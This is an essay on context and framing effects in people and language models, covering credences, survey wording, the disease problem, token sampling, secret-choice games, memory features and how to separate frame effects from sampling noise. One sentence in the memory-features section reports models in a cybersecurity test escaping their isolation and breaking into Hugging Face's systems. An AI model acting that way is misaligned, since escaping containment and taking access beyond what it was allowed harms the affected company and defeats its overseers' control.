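# Context effects in people and in language models: does it matter that people carry memory and bodily state between questions?

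## Framing effects, degrees of belief and the question of persistence

A context effect is a change in an answer that comes from the wording or surroundings of a question and not from new information on its subject. Survey researchers and psychologists have recorded such effects in people for decades. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, show them too. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, or the probability it gives to the same answer. In people, context effects raise doubt about whether there was a settled opinion to report. In models the doubt is more basic, because nobody has established that a model has opinions at all, although researchers who test models routinely describe how confident the models are. A person also comes to the second question with a memory of the first and in the same body, while a model that starts a new conversation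 has only what it learned in training and the text it receives. It is unclear whether this difference matters and, if it does, in which direction.

### Degrees of belief

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, usually given as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident that a proposition is true has a credence of 0.8 in it (*Bayesian Epistemology*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, the philosopher Elizabeth Jackson puts her credence that she will go to the gym later in the day at about 0.8, and her credence that the sun will rise tomorrow at about 0.9999. She believes both propositions, but only the credences show that she is more confident in the second.

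Most philosophers who work with credences accept two rules for them. Probabilism requires that a person's credences in a set of rival possibilities, one of which must be true, are never negative and add up to 1. The Principle of Conditionalization requires that when a person gets new evidence, their credence in whatever it excludes drops to 0 and their remaining credences grow by a common factor until they add up to 1 again. For example, a detective might have credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the guilt of three suspects, then learn that the third was abroad. The third credence should fall to 0 and the other two should rise to 0.625 and 0.375. If a colleague had instead asked the detective who was guilty in different words, the new wording would have excluded no suspect, so the credences should have stayed the same.

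An agent who breaks the first rule can lose money whatever happens, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with bets. An agent has a credence of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation, and pays for bets accordingly: $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent spends $105 and gets back $100. Both credences have to belong to the same agent, because two strangers who held one each would simply disagree, and neither would have made this mistake. Calling credences incoherent therefore requires attributing them to a single bearer, which could be a person, a model or something smaller.

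People often break these rules. Early theorists treated credences as coherent by definition, but Jackson reports that philosophers have largely abandoned that assumption. She takes human credences to be real mental states that can be fuzzy, messy and incoherent. On her view, a person whose confidence shifts with the wording still has credences, though they are defective.

Philosophers now also tie credence less closely to behaviour. An older view identified a credence with a betting price, so that a person who would pay 80 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Jackson repeats a counterexample from Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, in which a Zen monk is sure which mountain stands across the valley but will not bet on anything because he cares about no outcome. She also notes that many people know cockroaches are harmless but would still leave the room to avoid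 one. People's choices are therefore an imperfect guide to their beliefs, and the best-known experiment on framing tests choices.

### Context effects in people

A framing effect is a context effect in which two descriptions of the same facts get different responses. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from a 2005 survey in the United States, in which 51% of respondents were in favour of legally allowing doctors to give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", but 44% were in favour of allowing doctors to assist such patients "in committing suicide".

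Some famous wording effects are weaker evidence of inconsistency. In January 2003, 68% of Pew's respondents favoured military action in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question included the possibility of thousands of casualties among US forces. The longer question introduces a new consideration, so a person who answers the two differently may still be consistent.

A question-order effect occurs when earlier questions change people's answers to later ones. In December 2008 Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they were satisfied with the way things were going in the country. Among those who had just been asked about George W. Bush's performance as president, 88% were dissatisfied, compared with 78% of those who had not. The order of the questions hardly changed approval of Bush.

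In *Measurement*, the psychologist Norbert Schwarz describes another case, which Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found in 1981. Fewer people supported legal abortion for a married woman who wants no more children if they had first answered a question about a likely serious defect in the baby. Schwarz argues that respondents can rarely retrieve a finished opinion from memory. They form an answer on the spot from whatever comes to mind, and an earlier question affects what comes to mind.

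Context can shift reports of fact as well as opinions. Schwarz and colleagues asked Germans how much television they watched. On an answer scale that ran from "up to 2 1/2 hours" a day to "more than 4 hours", 37.5% reported more than two and a half hours. On a scale that ran from "up to 1/2 an hour" to "more than 2 1/2 hours", only 16.2% did. Schwarz thinks respondents assume the middle of the scale is the typical amount and place themselves relative to it. If so, they are treating the scale as information about what is normal, and context effects are harder to distinguish from new information than the definition suggests.

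### The disease problem

The standard demonstration of framing comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Tversky and Kahneman gave short questionnaires to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia, asking them to imagine a disease outbreak that would probably kill 600 people and choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 read the outcomes described as lives saved. Programme A would save 200 people, while Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose Programme A, the certain option.

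A second group, of 155, read the same outcomes described as deaths. Under programme C, 400 people would die. Under programme D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose C, although C is the same as A (200 live, 400 die) and D is the same as B. No student saw both versions, but if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students (72% minus 22%) would have chosen the certain programme in the first version and the gamble in the second. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

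They explain this by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further gain or loss counts for less than the one before. The word "saved" sets the reference point at everyone dying, so survivors count as gains. Saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so saving 200 for certain seems better than a one-third chance of saving 600. The word "die" sets the reference point at everyone living, so deaths count as losses. Because 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths seems better than 400 for certain.

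The disease experiment measured students' choices but not their credences. The problem gave them the probabilities and asked which programme they favoured, so a student could have had the same credences under both descriptions and still have switched. The experiment therefore shows that preferences depend on description, but it provides little evidence about whether credences do. The television study comes closer to testing that, since it asked people a factual question.

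### How a language model produces an answer

A language model takes in text and outputs probabilities for what comes next. Keeling and Street (2024) describe the steps in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, a philosophical paper from Google Research. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for tokens that occur in similar surroundings. A stack of processing layers then revises each list based on the other tokens. Finally, the model scores every token in its vocabulary on how well it would continue the text, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

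The numbers that govern these steps are called weights, and a model often has hundreds of billions of them. During training, the model estimates the next token in a passage from the internet, an algorithm measures how far its probabilities were from the actual next token, and every weight shifts slightly to reduce the error. After a vast number of repetitions, training stops, and the weights stay fixed while people use the model. The context window is all the text the model can take into account when it produces its next token, including the question, anything earlier in the conversation, and any instructions from the company that runs the service. A fresh conversation is one that contains no text from any earlier conversation.

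To produce an answer, the software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, which is called sampling. After "Who directed Fight Club?" it may well draw "David". It then adds this to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, and may next draw "Fincher". The software generates every reply this way, one token at a time.

Whoever runs the model can also adjust the lottery with a setting called temperature. If x_k is the score of token k and T is the temperature, the probability of the token is

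p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ_i exp(x_i / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose, to keep it simple, that only two tokens are in play, "Yes" with a score of 2 and "No" with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, "Yes" has a probability of 0.88. At 0.5 it has 0.98, and at 2 it has 0.73. "Yes" stays ahead throughout, but low temperatures exaggerate its lead and high ones shrink it. Some methods of sampling go further and leave unlikely tokens out of the lottery altogether.

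A model's answer can therefore vary for two reasons. When the weights, text and temperature are fixed, the probabilities are fixed too, and any difference between answers is sampling variation, which comes from the random draw. Prompt-dependence is a model's tendency to give different answers or probabilities when the text around the same question changes. It is the counterpart of context effects in people. Keeling and Street mention "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" as the sort of pair to which models can and do assign different probabilities. Someone who puts each wording to a model once and gets two different answers cannot tell which of these caused the difference without running each wording many times or looking at the probabilities.

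### Reading a model's confidence

Researchers have three usual ways of putting a number on a model's confidence, and Keeling and Street illustrate them all with the same film:

- Stated confidence: the researcher asks how confident the model is that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and the reply is "75%".
- Agreement over repeated runs: the researcher asks 100 times who directed *Fight Club*, and 95 replies name Fincher, for a reading of about 95%.
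- Probability of the answer word: the researcher asks whether it is true or false that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and the model assigns 75% to the word "True".

Keeling and Street think it plausible but unproven that models have credences, and they doubt that any of these methods reliably measures them. The figure a model states is sampled, so the next run might give a different one, such as 80%. They allow that people may likewise report any number near their real credence.

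Repeated runs reduce the effect of chance, but how often the answers agree then depends on the temperature. In the two-token example, the same model given the same question would answer "Yes" about 98 times in 100 at one temperature and 73 times at another. Keeling and Street suggest using the training temperature, typically 1, and sampling from all tokens. This removes the distortion but does not explain why the spread of answers should match a degree of belief, and they know of no account that does.

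The probability of the answer word can be measured without sampling, but it is the probability of a word, not a degree of belief in a proposition. Since "Yes" is not the only way to agree, one might add up the probabilities of "Yes", "sure", "absolutely" and other words of agreement. Some probability also goes to irrelevant words (Keeling and Street's example is "triangle"), so one might then divide the total for agreement by the total for agreement and denial together. If words of agreement have 0.60 and words of denial 0.15, the estimated credence is 0.60 / 0.75, or 0.8. But the remaining 0.25 may include "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the proposition, and there is no obvious way to combine, say, a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably".

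Even a perfect formula of this sort would not remove prompt-dependence, because it would return one number for each wording. Keeling and Street consider it arbitrary to call one of those numbers the model's credence, since that favours one wording over others that mean the same. They note that a researcher could pool the results over many wordings, but they would want a separate reason to think that the pooled figure tracks a credence.

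### The question of persistence

A person who answers two versions of a question is the same continuing individual both times, while two fresh conversations with a model share its weights but nothing that happened in either conversation. One could draw two opposite conclusions from this difference, both reconstructed here rather than taken from a particular author. The first is that prompt-dependence counts more heavily against models than framing effects count against people, because memory and a body make a person a stable holder of belief however the question is worded, and a model has nothing comparable. The second is that it counts less heavily, because nothing carries over between fresh conversations, so a model that gives conflicting answers in two of them has not contradicted itself.

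## What a person and a model carry from one question to the next

Both conclusions depend on what persists in each case, and some simple notation makes this easier to see. Suppose a person answers a first question, q1. Let m1 stand for everything they remember at that moment, and b1 for their bodily state, including hunger, tiredness and mood. Then

answer1 = f(q1, m1, b1)

(m2, b2) = g(m1, b1, q1, answer1, e)

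where e is whatever else happens before the second question. Nobody can write out f and g in full, and they are here only to show what depends on what. According to the first line, memory and bodily state both affect the answer. According to the second, answering changes them. Someone who has just told an interviewer that the country is in a bad way will remember saying so when the next question comes, and may also be in a worse mood.

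For a model, the corresponding line is

answer1 ~ p(answer | w, c1)

where w is the weights, c1 is the text in the context window (including q1), and "~" marks a random draw. If the second question comes in the same conversation, the context has grown to c2 = c1 + answer1 + q2. In a fresh conversation, c2 is just q2, plus any standing instructions from the company. Because w stays the same, the first exchange can only affect the second answer if its text is still in the context. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, use similar notation to compare a model's answer to a question with nothing before it, p(y | x, ∅), and its answer after other text has built up, p(y | x, c).

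A person carries memory and bodily state from one question to the next. In the disease experiment, neither answer could influence the other, but only because different students answered each version. A researcher can give both versions to the same model weights in separate conversations, so that neither exchange affects the other.

Human memory holds both general knowledge and what happened a minute ago, and new experience keeps altering it. It has no single counterpart in a model, where general knowledge is in the weights and recent events are in the context.

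### Is the context window the whole operative state?

The operative state of a person or a model is whatever can change from moment to moment and affects the current answer. The claim that a model has only its context window is about this state. Shkolnikov (2026) states this claim precisely in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, writing that in a standard model with fixed weights, the tokens so far completely determine the model's internal state and therefore the scores of the possible next tokens.

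The random draw also affects the answer, but the only trace it leaves is the token it selected, which is now part of the text. Temperature can change between runs, but it carries no information about earlier questions. If a user returns to a conversation after a month, the model produces the same probabilities as it would have after a minute, provided the company still runs the same weights and hasn't added anything, such as the date, to the text.

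The cache is a better candidate for a separate memory. As a model processes a token, each layer computes two further lists of numbers from that token's list, a key and a value. The model compares later tokens with the key to determine how much of the value they take in. Recomputing the whole conversation's keys and values for every new token would be slow, so the software stores them in the cache. In a model with 4 billion weights, this takes 136 kilobytes per token and over 100 megabytes for a 20-turn conversation. The cache grows during a conversation and affects the next word, but the user never sees it.

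Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, show that it nevertheless contains no extra information. At each layer, the key K and value V of the token in position j are

K_j = R_j h_j W_K

V_j = h_j W_V

where h_j is the token's list of numbers at that layer after rescaling, W_K and W_V are fixed weights, and R_j is a rotation that depends only on the position. The lists at the bottom layer come straight from the text, and each layer computes its lists from those of the layer below. Anyone with the text and the weights can therefore rebuild the whole cache. Qasim and colleagues checked this on six models by generating 30 tokens with the cache and without it, always taking the highest-scoring token, and got identical text both times. In some models, certain layers look back over only a recent stretch of text, and rebuilding their keys also requires the token's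 position within that stretch.

The six models were small, with between 135 million and 4 billion weights, but the argument depends on their design, not their size. It also assumes that the software keeps the cache intact. Some systems discard parts of the cache to save space, and Qasim and colleagues found that five methods of doing so reproduced only 5% to 28% of the original tokens. A model with a reduced cache may answer differently from one with a full cache, but the difference comes from losing parts of the conversation, not from retaining information from outside it.

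The internal lists may represent things that the text never states, such as what the user probably wants. But a model with the same weights produces the same lists in any two conversations with identical text. By contrast, a person who reads a transcript of an interview they gave last year does not return to the state they were in when they gave it.

### The game of twenty questions

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. A person who has chosen a piano keeps that choice in memory, where the other player cannot see it. When a model replies that it has thought of an object, the text includes that claim but does not name any object.

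Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a model in this position "will not randomly select an object and commit to it", as a person would or should. Instead, it produces each answer to fit the ones already given. They describe the objects that still fit as existing "in superposition", a metaphor from physics for possibilities not yet narrowed to one, and each new answer rules some of them out.

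Many chat programs let the user rerun the latest reply, and Shanahan and colleagues use this as a test. Suppose a model in a guessing game has answered that its object is not alive, is found indoors and is larger than a suitcase. The user gives up, and the model replies that it was a piano. The user reruns the reply and gets a wardrobe. Both objects fit the earlier answers, but if the model had fixed on the piano at the start and reported it honestly, the second run would have named the piano too. The two runs had the same weights and the same text up to the final reply, so the difference must have arisen while the software was sampling that reply.

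In a controlled version with two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, Shkolnikov found that the models kept to a choice only when the text contained it. Each model received ten numbered options and an instruction to choose one secretly and respond only with "DONE". Every run had the same transcript at this point, so no run could contain a choice that another lacked. When the models were later asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten. In a second condition, the prompt stated the secret choice, for example option 8, and the models then assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%. In a third, Shkolnikov had a model name an option at random and left the name in the text, and the model's later answers matched that option in about 99% of cases.

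A model might still favour the same option in every run. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, devised a test that bears on this. They told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate runs whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, with 200 runs for each number. If a player fixes a number before hearing the question and answers honestly, then

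P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + ... + P(yes to 10) = 1

because the player says yes to a number exactly when it is the one they chose, and they chose exactly one. This holds whether they always choose 7 or vary their choice between games. Seven of the models never said yes to any number, for a total of 0. One version of GPT-4o came close to the right total, with 1.085, and said yes to 7 about 60% of the time. But when Huang and colleagues changed the range, its total was 2.18 for the numbers 1 to 3 and 0.08 for 1 to 20, so the result for 1 to 10 looks like a coincidence.

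Researchers disagree about how to describe such behaviour. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models secretly choose one of ten numbers or ten objects and answer another model's questions about it. After each answer, they asked a copy of the conversation which item the model had chosen, so that the question would not affect the original game. GPT-4o's reported choice changed on 43% of turns in the number game and 23% in the object game, and nearly every game had at least one change, whichever model was playing. They interpret this as an internal belief that drifts.

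Shkolnikov objects that asking for the choice adds text, which changes the model's state. The reply therefore shows which item the model favours after the question, not which item it held before. In Shkolnikov's experiment, answers to repeated questions shifted when the text contained no choice and were almost perfectly stable when it did. The shifting answers are better explained by the model not having made a choice than by a choice that drifted.

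Contradictions during a game are weaker evidence that the model never chose an object. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other things in size, weight, hardness and so on. It avoided contradicting itself in 13.5% of 200 games. They attribute the failures to the lack of a fixed object, but the model succeeded in only 21% of games when they named the object at every step, and in 27.5% when they also supplied the correct rankings. So it must also have been bad at the comparisons or at using the information it had.

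### Models with a private reasoning text

Many recent models write out reasoning before they reply, and the user sees only a summary of it or nothing at all. This reasoning could solve the problem by giving the model a place to record its object. Shanahan and colleagues point out in a footnote that a model could do this in a monologue hidden from the user, or in code in the visible conversation. The reasoning is part of the context, so an object written there is as fixed as one in the prompt, for as long as the software keeps the reasoning.

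*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard chat interfaces discard a model's reasoning between turns. In hangman, one player picks a secret word and the other guesses its letters. On 25 November 2025, the researchers asked Google's Gemini 3 to pick the word, and a summary of its reasoning showed that it had picked "GALAXY". When they asked whether the word contained an A, it answered no, and the new summary showed it reasoning about "JUNGLE". This was a single demonstration, and companies may have changed what they keep since then.

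Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a player who works only from the visible conversation cannot be guaranteed to answer guesses about a secret word correctly. Suppose the guesses so far have narrowed the word to "cat" or "car", and the next guess is T. The right answer is yes if the word is "cat" and no if it is "car". But the visible conversation is the same in both cases, so the player is equally likely to say yes in both and cannot be certain of being right in each.

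The proof assumes that either word could have been the secret. If training had led a model to use "cat" in every game, it could play consistently with nothing hidden in the conversation, because its weights would in effect hold the word. The proof shows that a model cannot pick a new word for one game, record it nowhere, and still reliably give answers that fit it.

Baldelli and colleagues measured how often models fail by running 50 games for each combination of model and method, using two sizes each of the open models GPT-OSS and Qwen3. After four turns they split the conversation into branches. In one they asked the model to reveal its word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate, using five candidates that fitted everything so far. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed, rejected the rest and had not given the word away earlier.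 Models without their earlier reasoning passed 2% to 12% of the time, and models that kept all of it passed 82% to 98%. A private note, rewritten every turn and usually under 100 tokens, worked about as well in the three larger models (92% to 100%) and somewhat less well in the smallest (76%).

Keeping the full reasoning was not always enough. In a second game, the model played a patient with a secret illness, and pass rates ranged from 16% to 82%. The smaller Qwen3 model, which often revealed the illness, had the 16% rate.

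A model can succeed at a game with a hidden number without having chosen the number earlier. Huang and colleagues adapted a magic trick in which a player thinks of four numbers, shuffles and removes some of them as instructed, and always ends with the number they had set aside earlier. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, got this right in all 150 games, while DeepSeek-V3, without written reasoning, did so in 4. The earlier replies are stock phrases such as "Okay! I've got 4 numbers", so a model can make up four numbers at the end, write them in its reasoning and work through all the steps at once. Huang and colleagues attribute the success to the written reasoning, not to a hidden memory.

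### Memory features in assistants and agents

Several features of commercial products can carry information from earlier conversations into a new one, and all but one do it by adding text to the model's input.

The simplest is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places before the user's first message. Shanahan and colleagues describe how this text, which the user doesn't see, can set the scene and describe the character the model is to play. The system prompt is ordinary context, but it may be much longer than the user's question. If the company changes it between two conversations, the same question may get a different answer even though the model's weights are the same.

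Saved memories are facts that software extracts from earlier conversations and stores outside the model. One note in Baldelli and colleagues' experiments recorded that the user was a medical resident. Retrieved notes are similar, but the software searches a larger store and fetches only the entries most relevant to the current message. Other systems compress earlier exchanges into summaries. Baldelli and colleagues tested four research systems that use different combinations of these methods, and inserted whatever each one retrieved into the system prompt. Geng and colleagues also treat the persistent memory that companies have added to their assistants as a way for experience to accumulate in the context.

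With such a feature, the formula for the first answer in a new conversation becomes

answer ~ p(answer | w, s + r(D, q) + q)

where s is the system prompt, q is the question, D is the store of notes and r(D, q) is the part of the store that the software picks out for this question. The model still works only from its weights and the text in front of it. But D can change between conversations and affect the answer, so the operative state of the whole product is larger than the context window. Rewording the question may also change which notes the software fetches. A difference between two answers could then come from the notes and not from the wording itself.

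These stores hold only what someone has put into words. The four research systems passed the hangman test between 0% and 14% of the time, about as badly as models with no memory. Their notes contained the rules and the user's guesses but not the secret word, which had never appeared in the conversation.

Agents, which are models that software runs repeatedly to carry out a task, depend even more on outside storage. Shkolnikov discusses an incident in which models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their intended isolation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models exchanged messages that were stored outside them, while the surrounding software kept track of the task and fed results back to them. Such a message or file affects a model's next step when the software puts it into the context.

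Further training is the exception, because it changes the weights. If a company trains a model on new material, including past conversations, the next conversation starts from w′ instead of w, even if its context is empty. The change applies to everyone who uses the new version, whereas a saved note affects only the conversations the software adds it to. Training also doesn't necessarily leave a record of any particular event. Luo and colleagues trained a Qwen model to keep its reported choice stable in their number game. The share of turns on which the choice changed fell from 37% to 14%, though it still changed at least once in 95% of games. The training altered how the model played every game without giving it a memory of any particular one.

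The table compares what lasts over different periods. For the shortest period, *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) gives the usual estimate that people can hold about four items in working memory, each of which may be a complex idea. A model has no natural lifespan, so "a lifetime" in the table means as long as a company keeps it in use. Saved notes could last longer, because they are text that a company could pass to the model's successor.

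| Period | Person | Model without memory features | Model with memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second | About four items in working memory; the present state of the body; long-term memory | The weights; the text in the context window; a cache that the software can rebuild from them | The same, with any inserted notes forming part of the text |
| A conversation | Much of what was asked and answered; mood and tiredness, which may shift | The weights; the text, until it outgrows the window; private reasoning only if the software keeps it | The same, plus the store of notes, which may grow |
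| A month | Some memory of the conversation; knowledge and habits; a body that has changed a little | The weights, unless the company replaces them; the conversation only if someone saves and reopens it | The weights, unless the company replaces them; saved notes and summaries, unless someone deletes them |
| A lifetime | Some memories and skills; one continuous, ageing body | The weights, until the company retrains or retires the model | The weights, until the company retrains or retires the model; possibly the notes, which a later model could use |

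## Asking the same question twice from the same starting state

To measure how much a frame affects one respondent, a researcher would like to ask both versions of a question without the first answer influencing the second, which is hard to do with people. Psychologists who study testing faced the same problem long before language models existed, and in their theory they dealt with it by imagining a procedure that nobody could carry out.

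### Mr. Brown and the United Nations

Classical test theory, a long-standing account of error in psychological tests, treats an observed score O as the sum of a true score T and a random error E, such as the effect of a headache on the day of the test:

O = T + E

The equation has no definite meaning until someone specifies what counts as error. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002), in *Functional Thought Experiments*, explain that psychologists borrowed their definition from astronomy. Repeated measurements of a star's position differ slightly, and the true value is the average they would approach if the measurements continued forever. This works for stars because one measurement doesn't affect the next. But people learn, get tired and become familiar with the test, so their later answers depend on their earlier ones.

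In their 1968 textbook on the theory, Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick avoided this problem with a thought experiment that Paul Lazarsfeld had proposed in 1959. An interviewer asks Mr. Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, then washes his brain and asks him again, many times over. Mr. Brown isn't certain how he feels, so he sometimes says yes and sometimes no. The proportion of favourable answers estimates his probability of giving one, which is his true score.

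Borsboom and colleagues call this a functional thought experiment because it serves as a "semantic bridge" between the mathematics of probability and real people, rather than supporting or refuting a theory. The mathematics suits rolls of a die, and washing Mr. Brown's brain between questions makes his answers enough like rolls of a die for the mathematics to apply to them.

The story doesn't specify exactly what the washing removes. If it returned Mr. Brown's memory and bodily state completely to their starting point, and if those two things and the question fully determined his answer, he would say the same thing every time. So if his answers vary, either answering is partly random, or the washing removes only his memory of the interview and lets other things change, such as whether he has a headache. The washing must also leave intact what he knows about the United Nations, or he would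 have no opinion to measure.

### Fresh conversations as repeated trials

Starting a fresh conversation removes the earlier exchange but leaves the model's general knowledge intact, which is roughly what Lazarsfeld imagined doing to Mr. Brown. The source of any variation in the answers is clearer for the model than for Mr. Brown, because repeated runs of the same prompt should differ only through sampling.

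*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) describes repeated runs of a model as the direct counterpart of giving a person the same test repeatedly. The errors come from sampling, rounding in the computer's arithmetic and unannounced changes to the model, rather than from mood or fatigue as they would in a person. Researchers usually retest people after an interval, and *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) gives two weeks as an example. In that time a person may forget many of their answers, but they also have new experiences. A model can take the test again immediately from the same starting state.

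In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models and Human Decision Makers*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested six models for framing effects, starting a new conversation for every run. They used a version of the disease problem and three similar problems about a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. In 120 runs per frame, GPT-4o-mini chose the certain option 83% of the time when the problem described gains and 23% when it described losses. Tversky and Kahneman's students chose it 72% and 22% of the time. All six models shifted in the same direction, by 27 to 79 percentage points.

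The percentages for GPT-4o-mini and the students are similar, but each student answered once, while the same model answered every time. The model's percentage therefore shows how often that model gives an answer, but the students' percentage doesn't show how often any one student would give it.

### How many students would have switched?

Assume that the two groups of students were alike, and that each student had a definite answer to both versions, although they gave only one. Let a be the share who would have chosen the certain option both times. Since 72% chose it when they read about lives saved, a share of 0.72 − a would have chosen it only in that version. Since 22% chose it when they read about deaths, 0.22 − a would have chosen it only in that one. The share who would have answered the two versions differently is therefore

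s = (0.72 − a) + (0.22 − a) = 0.94 − 2a

Neither a nor 0.22 − a can be negative, so a is between 0 and 0.22, and s is between 0.50 and 0.94. Both extremes are possible. If s is 0.50, half of the students switch, all from the certain option to the gamble. If s is 0.94, 72% switch in that direction, 22% switch in the opposite direction, and the remaining 6% choose the gamble both times.

Tversky and Kahneman's data don't exclude the second extreme, but it is implausible if their explanation is right, because describing outcomes as deaths should make the gamble more attractive, not less. The lower bound is also uncertain, because with about 150 students in each group, chance could have made the 50-point gap about 10 points too large or too small.

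Borsboom and colleagues note that experiments with a treatment group and a control group also rely on a thought experiment about how the people in one group would have responded in the other. In the disease problem, the difference between the groups puts limits on how many students would have switched answers, but it can't show which ones.

Perhaps 72% of the students were sure to choose the certain option in the first version and 28% were sure not to. Or perhaps the students were like Mr. Brown, and each had a 72% chance of choosing it. With only one answer from each student, we can't tell which is true.

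### Separating the frame from the random draw

Now take a single model that chooses the certain option with a probability of 0.72 in the first version and 0.22 in the second. A researcher asks it each version once, in separate conversations. The answers differ if the model picks the certain option and then the gamble, or the gamble and then the certain option. The probability of this is

0.72 × 0.78 + 0.28 × 0.22 = 0.62

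Only part of this 62% is due to the frame, because answers also vary when the wording is identical. If the researcher asks the first version twice, the two answers differ with a probability of 2 × 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.40. For the second version, the probability is 2 × 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.34.

The table sets the model beside the two extreme groups of students. All three columns produce the same headline result, 72% and 22%.

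| Choice in the "saved" version, then the "die" version | 100 students, fewest switches | 100 students, most switches | One model, 100 pairs of runs (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, certain | 22 | 0 | 16 |
| Certain, gamble | 50 | 72 | 56 |
| Gamble, certain | 0 | 22 | 6 |
| Gamble, gamble | 28 | 6 | 22 |
| Different answers | 50 | 94 | 62 |

In every column, subtracting the third row from the second gives 50, the gap between the two percentages. That gap measures how far the frame moves the model's probabilities. The raw rate of disagreement doesn't measure this, because a model that chose each option half the time in both versions would give different answers in 50% of pairs even though the frame had no effect.

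It might seem enough to subtract the disagreement that sampling produces anyway. But if p and q are the probabilities of the certain option in the two versions, then

disagreement across frames = average disagreement within a frame + (p − q)²

In the example, subtracting the average within-frame rate of 0.37 from 0.62 leaves 0.25, or 25 points. The real gap is 50 points, because the subtraction gives the square of the gap (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). It is simpler to run each version many times and compare the percentages directly. The margin of error for this gap would be about 38 points with 10 runs per version and about 11 points with 120.

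Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked three models for advice on decisions such as whether to start a treatment or invest in a friend's company. One version of each question gave the chance of a good outcome, for example 60%, and the other gave the 40% chance of not getting it. The models had to answer yes, no or uncertain. Their answers differed between repeated runs of the same version 7.12% of the time and between versions 34.32% of the time, so sampling and other noise cannot explain most of the disagreement between versions. When each version stated both probabilities, that disagreement fell to 6.68%, about the same as between repeats.

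Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so the software always picked the highest-scoring token. This keeps random variation low, but it can hide an effect. If a frame lowers a model's probability for an answer from 95% to 60%, that answer is still the most likely one, so the output doesn't change.

Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, found almost exactly this in Jev, a model that returns a choice together with its probabilities. In the original disease problem, Jev chose the certain option in 100% of runs in the gain version and 97% in the loss version. The frame barely changed its choices, but the probability it gave to the gamble was 34 points higher in the loss version. In a reworked problem, Jev chose the certain option in all 1,000 runs, but the loss version lowered the gamble's probability by about 11 points.

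Other researchers make the same separation with larger sets of wordings. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures how much each model's answers to each question vary over 10 random draws with one wording, and separately over 30 wordings at temperature 0. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36% of the variance in originality to the prompt and 11% to differences between runs of the same model. For the variance in quantity of output, it attributes 4% to the prompt and 34% to differences between runs. A researcher who ran each prompt once and compared how much the model wrote could easily mistake chance for an effect of the prompt.

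### One respondent and many

When GPT-4.1 answered Chandramouli and Gernand's problems without extra information, it chose the certain option in all 120 gain runs and in 38% of the loss runs. This is a 62-point change in the behaviour of one system. We could infer from a 62-point gap between two groups of people that at least 62% of them would switch, but not how strongly the frame affected any particular person.

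Pooling results across problems can make a model study ambiguous too. The 38% covers four different problems, so we can't tell from it alone whether GPT-4.1's answers varied on all of them or whether it always took the certain option on some and rarely on others. Researchers can settle this by looking at the repeated runs of each problem separately, which they can't do with students who answered once.

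In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked 20 models to choose between gambles, running each prompt 10 times, and gave the same gambles to 360 people, whom they treated as "a single population distribution". Framing had little effect on models trained for mathematical reasoning, but it strongly affected conversational models, more than it affected the pool of people.

That last comparison doesn't establish that individual people are more consistent than conversational models. In pooled results, people who switch in opposite directions cancel out. If half of a group chose the certain option in each version, the gap would be zero even if every member had switched. A model tested alone has no group in which its switches could cancel out, but that doesn't make it less consistent than a person would be in the same test.

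The same problem affects decisiveness, which Ge and colleagues define as the share of answers that go to the more popular option, averaged over all the choices. They report that the models are rather decisive compared with people, but a high score means that a model keeps giving the same answer, whereas for the pool it means that people agree with one another. If 180 of the 360 people were certain of one option and the other 180 were certain of the alternative, the pool would get the lowest possible score, 0.5.

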